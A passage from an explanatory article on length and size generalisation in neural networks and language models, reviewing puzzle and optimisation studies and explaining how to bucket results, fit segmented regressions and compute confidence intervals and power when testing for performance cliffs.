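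The results for proofs are less encouraging. In a second task, Rameshkumar and colleagues turned the graphs into statements such as "everyone who is A is B" and asked models only for the next step of a proof. Reasoning models started to fail at lookaheads of about 16 to 32, and their scores then levelled off near chance, at about 50% with two branches and 25% with four. In a collection of real mathematical proofs, the median length was 16 lines and the 75th percentile was 32. If one line were comparable to one step of lookahead, half the proofs would be longer than the size at which models start to fail. The comparison is loose, but the models also became abruptly worse at finding a planted error in these proofs as the proofs got longer.

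### Carrying out a plan that is already known

Shojaee and colleagues also added a solution method to the prompt, but the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. For Checker Jumping, the method was a search that tries moves and backtracks when they fail, so the model still had to find the solution. The Tower of Hanoi result is more informative because the prompt gave the complete procedure. It suggests that the models' failures came from carrying out the method rather than from lacking one.

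Sinha and colleagues interpret the Tower of Hanoi failures in this way too, since the models start with a correct plan and follow it for many moves. Besides the running sum over many turns, they tested how much a model can do in a single answer. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, followed by a list of words, and has to return the total. For each model, they looked for the longest list on which it got at least 80% of the totals right. The last column converts this length into an error rate, assuming errors are independent and equally likely at every word.

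| Model | Longest list | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

Tests with lists of ten words would hardly distinguish these models. Writing out the steps was essential, because even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six words when they had to answer directly. The lengths don't carry over to puzzles, because a model can add up parts of a list separately and in any order, whereas each move in the Tower of Hanoi depends on the position left by all the earlier ones. The search for the longest list also assumes that accuracy never rises as lists get longer, and it produces one number per model instead of a curve of accuracy against length.

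A model that writes out a full solution has to keep track of the disks itself. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, October 2025) removed this requirement by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time in software that blocked illegal moves and displayed the new position after each legal one. Both models' scores collapsed at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once, even though an illegal move no longer ruined the attempt.

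The models returned to earlier positions and often repeated their moves there, although their prompt contained the full history of moves. At eight disks, about 40% of the short sequences that followed a repeated position were ones the model had already played. Su and colleagues suspect that models asked for a full solution can reproduce one memorised from training, which is harder to do from an unfamiliar position. That would fit a hidden training range, but the evidence is limited because the study has one run per model and size, covers only two older models and stops at eight disks.

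### Claims of cliffs in larger test collections

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 language models on 44 kinds of generated problems. It addresses both of Lawsen's main objections by using a solver to check that each instance has a solution and by leaving out any instance whose answer might not fit within the model's output limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Tower of Hanoi puzzles have at most eight disks.

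They report that accuracy drops suddenly rather than gradually as the puzzles grow. Most of the open models did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. Compounding errors alone don't explain this, because a model that solved only half of the five-disk puzzles would still solve about 24% with six disks if its accuracy per move stayed the same. Their Sudoku example is much weaker evidence. Models scored 80–90% on 4 by 4 grids and under 10% on 9 by 9 grids, but the larger grid has five times as many cells, and two grid sizes are too few to show whether the drop is sudden.

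In other results from the same paper, accuracy doesn't seem to drop suddenly. When asked to colour a graph so that neighbouring nodes differ, the open model GPT-OSS fell from 100% accuracy at 12 nodes to 77% at 40. On puzzles in which letters stand for digits, such as SEND + MORE = MONEY, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a richer structure gives the model more ways to find the answer. Longer words can repeat more letters and add columns to the sum, each of which rules out some digits, so word length may not measure difficulty here.

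On the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, ordinary models failed at step 23 of 127 and reasoning models at step 89. Both kinds score zero under exact match, so the accuracy curve doesn't show that the reasoning models got much further.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for six models, ranging from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, solving about 80% of all instances, but a model's limit on one puzzle was a poor predictor of its limit on another. On the Tower of Hanoi, GPT-5 Pro failed at the fourth difficulty level, where only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. DeepSeek V3.2 was also the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level, although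 it failed early on several other puzzles.

Utsho and colleagues separate wrong answers from "collapses", which are answers that are incomplete or that the checking software can't read. Counting collapses separately is close to what researchers would need to settle Lawsen's point about models that stop early. GPT-5 Pro had almost no collapses, so nearly all its failures were complete but wrong answers. For Kimi K2 Thinking, collapses made up nearly half of all outcomes. The researchers didn't raise the token limit for harder levels, so some of these answers may have reached the limit before they were finished.

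The study's evidence for sudden drops is less convincing. It places a model's limit where accuracy falls most steeply, but every declining curve has a steepest point, even that of a model with a constant error rate. The average over all puzzles and models falls most between levels 3 and 4. The researchers defined these levels to try to match difficulty across very different puzzles, and the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3. Utsho and colleagues also assume that accuracy would decline gradually with genuine step-by-step reasoning and abruptly with reliance on familiar patterns. The accuracy of the 99% model in the table above declines gradually when measured against moves and abruptly when measured against disks, so the shape of the curve can't be used to distinguish the two explanations unless the size measure is fixed first.

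### Tests that don't need the training data

One way around not knowing the largest puzzle in a model's training data is to change the rules. If disks may move only between neighbouring pegs, the largest disk has to move twice and the smaller ones have to cross from one end to the other three times, so n disks take M(n) = 3·M(n − 1) + 2 moves. This gives 2, 8, 26, 80 and 242 moves for one to five disks, or 3ⁿ − 1 in general. Five disks therefore take almost as many moves as eight do under the usual rules. The variant also requires no search, because each position allows at most one legal move besides undoing the last one.

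If a model failed the variant at 242 moves and the ordinary puzzle at 255, the length of the answer would be a plausible cause of both failures. But if it could solve the ordinary puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and failed the variant with three disks, which takes 26, its success on the ordinary puzzle would probably be due largely to familiarity. Written-out solutions to the variant are surely rarer on the web, though a developer could have included them in training.

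A more direct method is to use a model whose training text is public. Researchers could search that text for Tower of Hanoi solutions and plot the count for each number of disks alongside the model's accuracy. The plot should cover every size, because a few outliers can set the training maximum, as they did in the translation data. The search would miss solutions in unusual notation, and the results may not apply to commercial models trained on other text.

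When only a model's weights are public, researchers can still add their own training range by fine-tuning one copy on puzzles with up to four disks and another on puzzles with up to six, with the same total number of moves in both sets. They could then test both copies on three to ten disks. If the drop in accuracy moves from just above four disks to just above six, it depends on the training range, but if both copies fail at the same size, something else is the cause. The result could be clear, since Barman and colleagues' fine-tuned addition models failed abruptly. The model may have seen larger puzzles in its original training, which could blur the comparison, so the variant with neighbouring pegs would be the best choice. Rameshkumar and colleagues propose a related experiment, fine-tuning a model on graphs with larger lookaheads to see whether it also improves on the same problems in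 ordinary language.

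## How to sort results by size and look for a cliff

The six cases measured size in different ways and found drop-offs of different shapes. The table takes one experiment from each.

| Experiment | Size measure | Training maximum | Largest size tested | Shape of the drop-off | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying strings, Variš and Bojar | Characters | 15 | 20 | From 100% to 0% | Network learned to write only the trained lengths |
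| Addition, Zhou and colleagues | Digits | 40 | 100 | None to severe, depending on the run | Trouble finding the matching digits |
| Formal tasks, Altabaa and colleagues | Input symbols or nodes | 32 | 256 | Depends on the task and the positional encoding | No single cause; training often misses a solution that exists |
| Random graphs, Yehudai and colleagues | Nodes | 50 | 150 | Error grows steadily | Nodes have more neighbours than in training |
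| Travelling salesman, MaskCO tested by Davidovitch and colleagues | Cities | 100 | 10,000 | Gap of 4% at 500 cities, 8% at 1,000, 362% at 10,000 | Unsettled; attention strays from nearby cities |
| Tower of Hanoi, Shojaee and colleagues | Disks | Unknown | 12 | Nearly perfect at 5 disks, near zero at 8 | Unsettled; errors in carrying out a known method |

In all six cases, the sizes at which a model failed could be handled another way, such as with a different data format, a network trained at that size or a conventional program, so size alone didn't make the problems unmanageable. The cases differ most in how closely the results link the drop in performance to the largest training size. The link is close in the string experiment, because accuracy was already zero in the first bucket above 15 characters. The travelling salesman tests include no sizes between 100 and 500 cities, so they can't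 show whether the gap widens suddenly at 101 cities or grows slowly. For the puzzles, the largest training size is unknown.

The evidence about causes is also uneven. The attention entry in the travelling salesman row comes from comparing two networks trained on 100 cities. Both attended mainly to nearby cities on maps of that size, but at 1,000 cities only the network with a built-in summary of each city's surroundings still did. Losing this focus on nearby cities probably explains a small part of the drop. Removing the summary component from ResizeCO raised its gap at 500 cities from 0.33% to 0.52%, while skipping the training at the test size did far more harm.

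### Choosing the size measure before the test

A researcher can measure the size of a sum by its number of digits, its number of tokens or its longest run of carries. If they try all three and report only the plot with the sharpest drop, the drop may be due to chance. It is safer to choose the measure closest to the suspected cause before seeing any results. For the Czech translations, that measure was the length of the output, and sorting by the length of the English source blurred the pattern.

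Sorting the same answers by a second measure of size then shows whether the pattern holds. The most informative problems are those that the two measures rank differently. For example, a model might be trained on sums of two numbers with up to 40 digits each, or 80 in total. A 60-digit number plus a 20-digit number exceeds the training maximum for the longer number but not for the total. Two 45-digit numbers exceed both maximums, but each number is only 5 digits over its limit, compared with 20 for the 60-digit number. A model that fails on the first kind of sum but succeeds on the second has trouble with long numbers rather than long inputs.

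In *Going with the Flow*, Kempinski and Kachman (2025) trained graph networks to estimate how much each of several agents contributes to the flow through a network whose links the agents control. Problem size has two natural measures here, the number of nodes (20 to 100) and the number of agents (5 to 20). A cliff could easily appear along one measure and not the other, because adding nodes only makes the graph bigger, while each agent has its own slot in the input. A model trained with 5 agents has never had to use the slots for agents 6 to 20.

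The number of agents also changes the scoring. The agents' shares add up to 1, so the average share is 0.2 with 5 agents and 0.05 with 20. An error of 0.02 is therefore 10% of the average share with 5 agents and 40% with 20. Kempinski and Kachman warn that the raw error shrinks as the number of agents grows. They calculate the correct answers exactly for 5 and 10 agents, but this takes too long for 20, so they estimate those answers from 10,000 random samples. A plot of the results against the number of agents would reflect all these changes as well as the networks' ability.

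### Where to put the bucket edges

In an invented example, a model trained on sizes up to 40 gets 90% right at every size up to 40 and 30% right above it. Large instances are rare in the test set, as they often are in collected data.

| Size | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct | 45 | 45 | 45 | 18 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

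There are three common ways to sort results by size. Equal-width buckets cover equal ranges of size, equal-count buckets hold about the same number of instances, and logarithmic buckets are each twice as wide as the one before.

| Buckets | Edges chosen without regard to 40 | With an edge at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 1–25: 90%; 26–50: 83%; 51–75: 30% | 1–20: 90%; 21–40: 90%; 41–60: 30%; 61–80: 30% |
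| Equal count | 1–10: 90%; 11–20: 90%; 21–30: 90%; 31–70: 54% | 1–10: 90%; 11–20: 90%; 21–40: 90%; 41–70: 30% |
| Logarithmic | 9–16: 90%; 17–32: 90%; 33–64: 60%; 65–128: 30% | 6–10: 90%; 11–20: 90%; 21–40: 90%; 41–80: 30% |

When no bucket edge falls at 40, the training maximum, the logarithmic buckets make the cliff look like a steady decline from 90% to 60% to 30%. The equal-count buckets make the drop appear to start at 31, inside the training range, and the equal-width buckets put most of it above 50. In each plot, one bucket spans 40 and averages good results with bad ones. With an edge at 40, all three methods show the same cliff in the right place.

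Even with a bucket boundary at the largest training size, wide buckets on either side can make a gradual decline look like a cliff. Suppose accuracy falls by one percentage point for each unit of size, from 99% at size 1 to 20% at size 80. The bucket 1–40 averages 79.5% and the bucket 41–80 averages 39.5%, which looks like a cliff of 40 points. With buckets of 39–40 and 41–42, the difference is 2 points.

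People do misread such plots. Korting, Lieberman and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Inference and Graphical Representation in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, showed volunteers graphs of bucketed data modelled on 11 economics studies and asked whether there was a jump at a given threshold. When there was none, people still saw one in about 5% of graphs with narrow buckets and 20% to 25% of those with wide ones. Wide buckets also made real jumps easier to notice. Equal-width and equal-count buckets gave almost the same results. Trend lines led to more false alarms in one round of the experiment but not in another, so it is simplest to leave them out.

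A reasonable scheme is to start at the training maximum and double the width of each successive bucket in both directions. For a maximum of 40, this gives 41–42, 43–46, 47–54, 55–70 and 71–102 above it, and 39–40, 35–38, 27–34 and 11–26 below. The narrow buckets need enough instances to give reliable scores, so anyone who can generate test instances should make extra ones near the maximum. They can then score each size from 36 to 45 separately.

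*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses a similar scheme on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the version that tests length, training outputs have at most 22 actions. The buckets are 24–26, 27–30, 31–35 and 36 or more actions, and accuracy generally declines as outputs get longer. But no bucket covers the training range, so the plot doesn't show how much accuracy the models had already lost by 24 actions.

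### A formula for the jump

A plot shows roughly where accuracy falls. To put a number on the fall at the training maximum N, one can fit this formula to the individual answers, without any buckets:

logit P(correct) = a + b·s + c·J + d·J·(s − N).

Here s is the size, and J is 1 for sizes above N and 0 otherwise. The *logit* of a probability P is ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. It is 0 at 50%, 1 at 73%, 2 at 88% and 3 at 95%. It has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line on this scale never predicts an accuracy above 100%. Statistical software finds the values of a, b, c and d that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely.

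Up to N, the last two terms are zero and the formula is a line with slope b. Above N, the training maximum, the line jumps by c and its slope changes by d, to b + d. A clean cliff has a strongly negative c. If performance holds up at first and then declines faster than before, c is near 0 and d is negative.

For example, let N = 40, a = 5, b = −0.05, c = −2 and d = −0.1. At size 40 the logit is 5 − 2 = 3, which is a probability of 95%. At size 50 it is 5 − 2.5 − 2 − 1 = −0.5, which is a probability of 38%.

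| Size | No change at 40 | Jump only (c = −2) | Change of slope only (d = −0.1) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 40 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 41 | 95% | 72% | 95% | 70% |
| 50 | 92% | 62% | 82% | 38% |
| 60 | 88% | 50% | 50% | 12% |

A jump and a change of slope both lead to 50% at size 60. Tests at sizes 40 and 60 alone can't tell them apart, but adding a test at size 41 would.

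The value of c needs to be converted back into percentages. A jump of −2 divides the odds of a correct answer by about seven. That lowers an accuracy of 95% to 73%, but it lowers 99.9% only to 99.3%, which few users would notice. For a score such as the optimality gap, the left-hand side of the formula can be replaced with the gap or its logarithm, and the right-hand side can stay the same.

The formula is a form of *segmented regression*, which health researchers use to evaluate the effect of a policy that began on a known date. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, urge researchers to propose before the analysis what form the change will take, such as a new level or a new slope, and note that many skip this step. For size tests, this means writing down beforehand whether the suspected cause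 should produce a jump, a change of slope or both. For example, running out of position labels should produce a jump, while growing node degrees should bend the curve gradually.

It is easy to forget to subtract N in the last term. The fitted curve would be the same without the subtraction, but c would measure the distance between the two lines at size 0. In the example, c would change from −2 to −2 + 0.1 × 40 = +2, making the cliff look like an improvement. Lopez Bernal and colleagues (2020) published a corrigendum to their tutorial because its formula could lead readers to misinterpret the estimates. The corrected formula subtracts the starting date in the same way.

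### When the formula finds a jump that isn't there

Economists have studied such jumps in *regression discontinuity* designs. If a school gives scholarships to everyone who scores above 80, students just above and just below that mark are otherwise much alike, so a jump in their later results is probably due to the scholarship. The method works best with many observations very close to the threshold. Numbers of digits or cities are whole numbers, so there are no observations between 40 and 41. The estimate of c therefore depends on extending two lines to a point, which assumes that the lines are straight.

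In *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable*, Kolesár and Rothe (2016) looked for a jump at age 40 in the wages of about 170,000 American men. No policy applies at that age, and the data show no jump. Straight lines fitted to ages within five years of 40 gave an estimate close to zero, a change of −0.008 in the logarithm of the wage. Lines fitted to all ages from 16 to 64 gave −0.140, or wages about 13% lower, because wages don't follow a straight line over a working life. More data didn't correct this error. In random samples of 10,000 men, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate from the wider age range almost never contained the true value, zero. Adding a quadratic term to the fit over the same ages brought the estimate to −0.001.

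The same error can occur with a model whose skill never changes. Suppose per-step accuracy is 0.99 at every length, the training maximum is 40 steps, and the tests are at 10, 30, 50 and 70 steps. The scores are 90%, 74%, 60% and 49%. On the logit scale, the line through the first two scores gives 61% at 40 steps, and the line through the last two gives 66%. The formula therefore produces a false improvement of about 5 points at the training maximum, which could hide a real drop of about the same size. For tasks scored by exact match over many steps, ln P is a better left-hand side than the logit, because constant per-step accuracy then gives a straight line.

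*The performance of interrupted time series designs* points out that each side needs at least two measured points, since one point doesn't determine a slope. The last example had only two on each side. A line always fits two points perfectly, so the fit couldn't show that the true curve bends. Detecting a bend takes at least three sizes per side.

Researchers can check the form of the curve the same way as in the wage test. They keep only the results from inside the training range, pretend the maximum is 20 or 30, and fit the formula again. If the false boundaries produce jumps about as large as the one at 40, the curve's shape is producing the jumps.

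Another safeguard is to limit how sharply the curve may bend. *PLRD* (2025), a method for estimating jumps, has no formal guarantee when the measure takes only discrete values, but its margin of error is still valid if the researcher commits to such a limit. A similar check can be done by hand. In the worked example with both changes, the logit is 3.05 at size 39 and 3.00 at size 40, so a smooth curve should reach about 2.95 at size 41. The actual value is 0.85, which is 2.1 lower. Without a jump, the slope would have to become over 40 times as steep in one step.

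It helps to look for jumps both by eye and with a statistical procedure, because the two methods produce different errors. Korting and colleagues also tested economists and other social scientists, who saw false jumps in just under 8% of finely bucketed graphs. A widely used statistical procedure found false jumps in 23% of the same data sets. Accepting a jump only when the expert and the procedure agreed reduced false alarms to 2.6%, but also missed more real jumps.

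### Other things that change at the same size

Even a real jump at N may have little to do with size. In SCAN, the command "jump around left thrice" produces 24 actions, so no command of this form can occur in training data that stops at 22. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) reports that about 80% of the long test commands contain this pattern. A model that handled length perfectly but had never learned the pattern would score about 20%, and the best earlier result for a neural network was 20.8%. The paper therefore adds splits at other lengths, with more examples of the pattern in training.

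Collected test sets can have the same problem. In *Neural QAOA²*, Zheng, Wu and Liu (2026) trained a network to divide optimisation problems into pieces small enough for a quantum computer, using training problems with 51 to 501 variables. All 40 test problems above that range came from two collections that the training data didn't include, and ten of them were spin glasses, a type the network had never trained on. The network still ranked well against other methods on these larger problems, but if it had done badly, it would have been impossible to tell whether size or type was the cause. Similarly, ResizeCO's gap was 2.05% on random maps of 10,000 cities and 5.4% on real maps of about 12,000 to 14,000, but the maps differ in layout as well as size, so the larger gap can't be attributed to size alone.

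Altabaa and colleagues designed one of their tasks to avoid such a change. The model must return the item at a numbered position, and longer inputs would normally bring higher position numbers not seen in training. They capped the numbers, so the longer tests only added irrelevant items. The cap makes the result easier to interpret, but it also makes the task easier than looking up any position in a long list.

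Difficulty usually changes with size as well. If it can be measured separately, for example by the number of carries, the formula can include it as another term. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) does something similar with publication dates, which are useful when a company keeps its training data secret but discloses the cutoff date. It compares language models on programming problems published before and after the cutoff, accounting for each problem's difficulty. Models did better on problems that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub, but only when the problems were published before the cutoff, as one would expect if the models had seen those solutions in training. The matching check for size is whether accuracy below the training maximum is higher at sizes that were common in training.

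### Training a second model with another maximum

All the methods so far look at a single model, so they can't separate the effect of exceeding the training maximum of 40 from the effect of larger instances being harder. A second model with a different training maximum separates the two. As in the translation experiment with one model per length, the researcher changes the training range and checks whether the drop moves with it.

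Suppose one model trains on sizes up to 40 and another on sizes up to 60. Both take the same test, and the results are split into buckets at sizes 40 and 60. Sizes 41 to 60 matter most because only one of the models has trained on them. Each maximum training size needs runs with several seeds, since two runs with the same maximum can differ as much as runs with different maximums.

Longer training examples contain more material, so raising the maximum length also changes either the number of examples or the total amount of data. Zhou and colleagues kept the total number of digits roughly equal by giving their models fewer sums when the maximum was higher. *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization* (2023) instead keeps the number of examples and their content similar. It generates the set with the longest commands first, then makes the shorter set by splitting each command at the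 words "and" and "after" and keeping as many parts as fit into half the original length. The shorter set has the same kinds of commands but fewer words in total. If the drop in accuracy moves in the same way under both methods, the amount of data is unlikely to be the cause.

### Reading the result

These invented scores show three possible outcomes. In each, the model trained up to 40 gives the same results.

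| Outcome | Trained up to 40: sizes 40, 50, 70 | Trained up to 60: sizes 40, 50, 70 |
|---|---|---|
| The cliff moves | 95%, 20%, 5% | 95%, 94%, 6% |
| The cliff stays | 95%, 20%, 5% | 95%, 21%, 5% |
| It does both | 95%, 20%, 5% | 95%, 70%, 5% |

If the cliff moves when the training limit changes, the drop depends on what the model trained on, and harder instances alone can't explain it. But the training data may have lacked something other than length. For example, raising the SCAN limit from 22 to 24 actions would let in the pattern with "thrice", and that alone might raise accuracy on long commands. Building long examples out of short ones, as Variš and Bojar did with sentences, helps to separate length from content.

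It also helps to measure how far the cliff moves when the training maximum increases. If models trained on sizes up to 40 and 60 fail at 45 and 65, both extrapolate by a fixed 5 units. If they fail at 60 and 90, both extrapolate to about 1.5 times their training maximum. The addition models did better than that, since their extrapolation factor rose with the training maximum.

Researchers should compare models at the same sizes as well as at the same multiple of their maximum training length. Zhu and Chiang trained networks on strings of up to 11, 21, 31, 41 and 51 bits and reported accuracy at about ten times each maximum, averaged over 20 seeds. On the task of looking up a named position, one version of the network scored between 55% and 60% at every maximum. Another rose from 63% with a maximum of 11 to 91% with a maximum of 31, then fell to about 85%. Longer training strings therefore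 improved accuracy at ten times the maximum only for the second version. These figures don't show whether the first version improved at any given length, because it was tested on 111-bit strings when its maximum was 11 and on 511-bit strings when its maximum was 51.

**The cliff stays in the same place.** In the table, the model trained up to size 60 fails at 50, inside its own training range. Training on larger instances hasn't helped, so the cause is probably something else, such as the difficulty of the task, too small a network, a limit on steps or output, or a reference solution whose quality changes with size. A useful next step is to train a model only on instances of size 50. If that model also fails, as happened for most of the hard formal tasks, extrapolation isn't the problem.

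A cliff can also stay at the same length even when it is far above both training maxima. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) argues that any given transformer has a length beyond which it can't produce most sequences, whatever the input. In its experiment, transformers trained to copy strings of up to 50 symbols were nearly perfect on short strings, then failed abruptly at a length that differed from model to model. This fits the theory, but it could also happen if the models had extrapolated to different degrees from the same training range. Training the same networks on strings of up to 100 symbols would help distinguish the two explanations. If each model still fails at the same length, the network itself is the likely limit, but if the failures begin at greater lengths, the training lengths were limiting the models.

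The first model's loss comes partly from its training range and partly from causes that both models share. In the last row of the table, accuracy at size 50 is 20% for the first model and 70% for the second. Between sizes 40 and 50, the first model lost 75 points, while the second lost 25, even though those sizes were within its training range. About 25 points of the first model's loss therefore come from harder instances or another shared cause, and the other 50 depend on the training range. The split is approximate, because the wider range may also have changed how well the second model learned in general. Even so, longer training examples would recover most of the loss, but not all of it.

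Sometimes the second model shows no cliff. Its performance may still drop on instances larger than those tested, so the result shows only that the cliff, if there is one, has moved beyond the largest size tested.

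## What a few large instances can show

Both the jump formula and the comparison of two training ranges need reliable scores at large sizes, where test instances are usually scarcest. Collected data tend to include few large instances, and large instances take longer to solve. In the travelling salesman tests, the solvers that supplied Davidovitch and colleagues with reference tours needed about 18 seconds per map at 500 cities, 3 minutes at 1,000 and 33 minutes at 10,000. There are 128 test maps at each of the two smaller sizes but only 16 at the largest. Solving another 112 maps of 10,000 cities would have taken more than 60 hours.

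### Three right out of five

If a model gets 85% right in the second-largest bucket and 3 out of 5 right in the largest, the 25-point drop is weak evidence that the model is less accurate on the largest problems. A model whose true accuracy is 85% gets three or fewer right out of five about one time in six.

A *confidence interval* gives a range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For k right answers out of n, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, the *Wilson interval* is

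(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n).

For 3 out of 5, the interval is (0.6 + 0.384 ± 0.576) / 1.768, or 23% to 88%, which includes the neighbouring bucket's 85%.

The *exact interval*, also called Clopper–Pearson, comes directly from the probabilities of each possible score. A model whose accuracy was at the lower end of the interval would get three or more right only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would get three or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. The most familiar interval, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is simpler than either and relies on averages of many results following a normal distribution.

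| Result | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% | 15% to 95% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% | 0% to 52% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% | 50% to 69% | 50% to 70% |

The normal interval includes an impossible 103% in the first row and has zero width in the next two, implying no uncertainty. With 100 instances, the three methods give nearly the same intervals.

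A perfect score on ten independent instances shows only that accuracy is at least about 74%, with 95% confidence. A model with accuracy p gets all ten right with probability p¹⁰, which is 5% when p is about 74%. (This bound is higher than those in the table because it puts the whole 5% risk on one side.) By the *rule of three*, a shortcut for such cases, the error rate after n instances without a mistake is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that accuracy is above 99% therefore takes about 300 instances without a mistake.

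A sharp drop in accuracy is easier to detect, as the second row of the table shows. If a model is right 90% of the time on small instances and fails all five large ones, those five are enough to show that something has gone wrong.

### When the normal interval is too narrow

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often such intervals contain the truth. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Under the same assumptions, one can calculate that it does so about 77% of the time with 10 questions and about 50% with 3. The interval misses more often on short tests mainly because they often end with all answers right or all wrong, which gives the interval zero width.

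The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval both kept their coverage close to 95% even in small tests. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely, and gives 22% to 88% for 3 correct answers out of 5. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one over the exact interval, which is usually wider than necessary.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal formula for language-model tests, but assumes a large number of questions and gives examples with 164 to 9,622. Bowyer and colleagues also accept the formula for tests with thousands of questions, so the two papers disagree less than they appear to. But sorting instances by size splits a large test into several small ones. For example, 500 instances split evenly into 20 buckets leave only 25 in each.

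Miller's advice on related questions applies at any size. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so those questions provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. On one reading test, accounting for this tripled the uncertainty. Similarly, 50 questions about one enormous graph can't replace questions about 50 different graphs. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction for groups of related questions also gives intervals that are too narrow when there is little data.

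### Twenty buckets, twenty chances to be wrong

If 20 buckets each have an independent 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses its true value is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Readers notice the most surprising bucket, even when chance produced it. If a model is right 90% of the time at every size and is tested on 20 buckets of 10 instances each, there is a 77% chance that at least one bucket scores 70% or lower. Someone who looks for a reason for that low score will often find one, such as the size being a power of two or a limit in the software.

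The standard correction is to divide the permitted 5% risk among the buckets. With 20 buckets, each gets a 99.75% interval, which is about one and a half times as wide as a 95% interval. A researcher can avoid the wider intervals by naming one comparison in advance, such as the bucket just below the training maximum against the bucket just above it. The researcher can still use the other buckets to look for possible causes to test on new instances.

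Two intervals can overlap even though the difference between their buckets is real. For scores of 90 and 79 out of 100, the Wilson intervals are 83% to 94% and 70% to 86%, but an approximate interval for the difference is 1 to 21 points. Calculating an interval for the drop is therefore better than comparing two error bars by eye.

### How many instances a comparison needs

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For two buckets of n instances each, with true accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their average p̄, a common approximation for 80% power is

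n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. To detect a fall from 90% to 70%, the formula gives 62 instances per bucket.

| True fall | Instances needed in each bucket |
|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 20 |
| 90% to 70% | 62 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 |
| 90% to 85% | 686 |

Small instances usually take little compute, so the buckets need not be equal in size. If thousands of small instances have already shown that accuracy in the lower bucket is 90%, about 30 large ones are enough to detect a fall to 70%. Five are far too few, because they would rule out 90% only if the model got at most two right, and a model whose accuracy has fallen to 70% does that badly just 16% of the time. The test would usually find no significant drop, which a careless reader could take as evidence that the model generalises.

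### Making more of the large end

The most direct remedy is to generate more large instances, which is easy for addition and for some language tasks. Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, wrote 1,000 questions per language about short stories and posed each one at eight lengths, up to 128,000 tokens, by adding passages that don't affect the answer. The longest length therefore has as many questions as the shortest.

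Asking the same questions at every length also allows a *paired* comparison, which Miller recommends. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in the short version and 80 in the long one. If the two sets of questions were unrelated, the drop would be 10 points, with an interval of about 0 to 20. If they are the same questions, and 12 went from right to wrong while 2 went from wrong to right, the interval narrows to about 3 to 17. The drawback is that generated instances may not resemble natural ones. Hengle and colleagues' long versions mainly add irrelevant text, whereas every clause in a long contract may matter.

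If you can't generate more large instances, you can merge buckets. Four buckets with 3 right out of 5 become one with 12 out of 20, and the confidence interval narrows from 23%–88% to 39%–78%, which excludes 85%. But merging hides where the drop happens. Scores of 5, 5, 2 and 0 out of 5 also add up to 12 out of 20, even though accuracy falls from 100% to 0% across those buckets.

Fitting one curve to all sizes, as the jump formula does, keeps every instance at its own size and lets the many small ones help estimate the trend. But it assumes a shape for the curve, and the usual interval doesn't include the risk that this shape is wrong. The interval may therefore look reassuringly narrow at the large end, where there are few points to check the curve against.

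*Partial pooling* is a compromise between trusting each bucket alone and trusting the curve. The estimate for a bucket is

w × (its own score) + (1 − w) × (the curve's prediction), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

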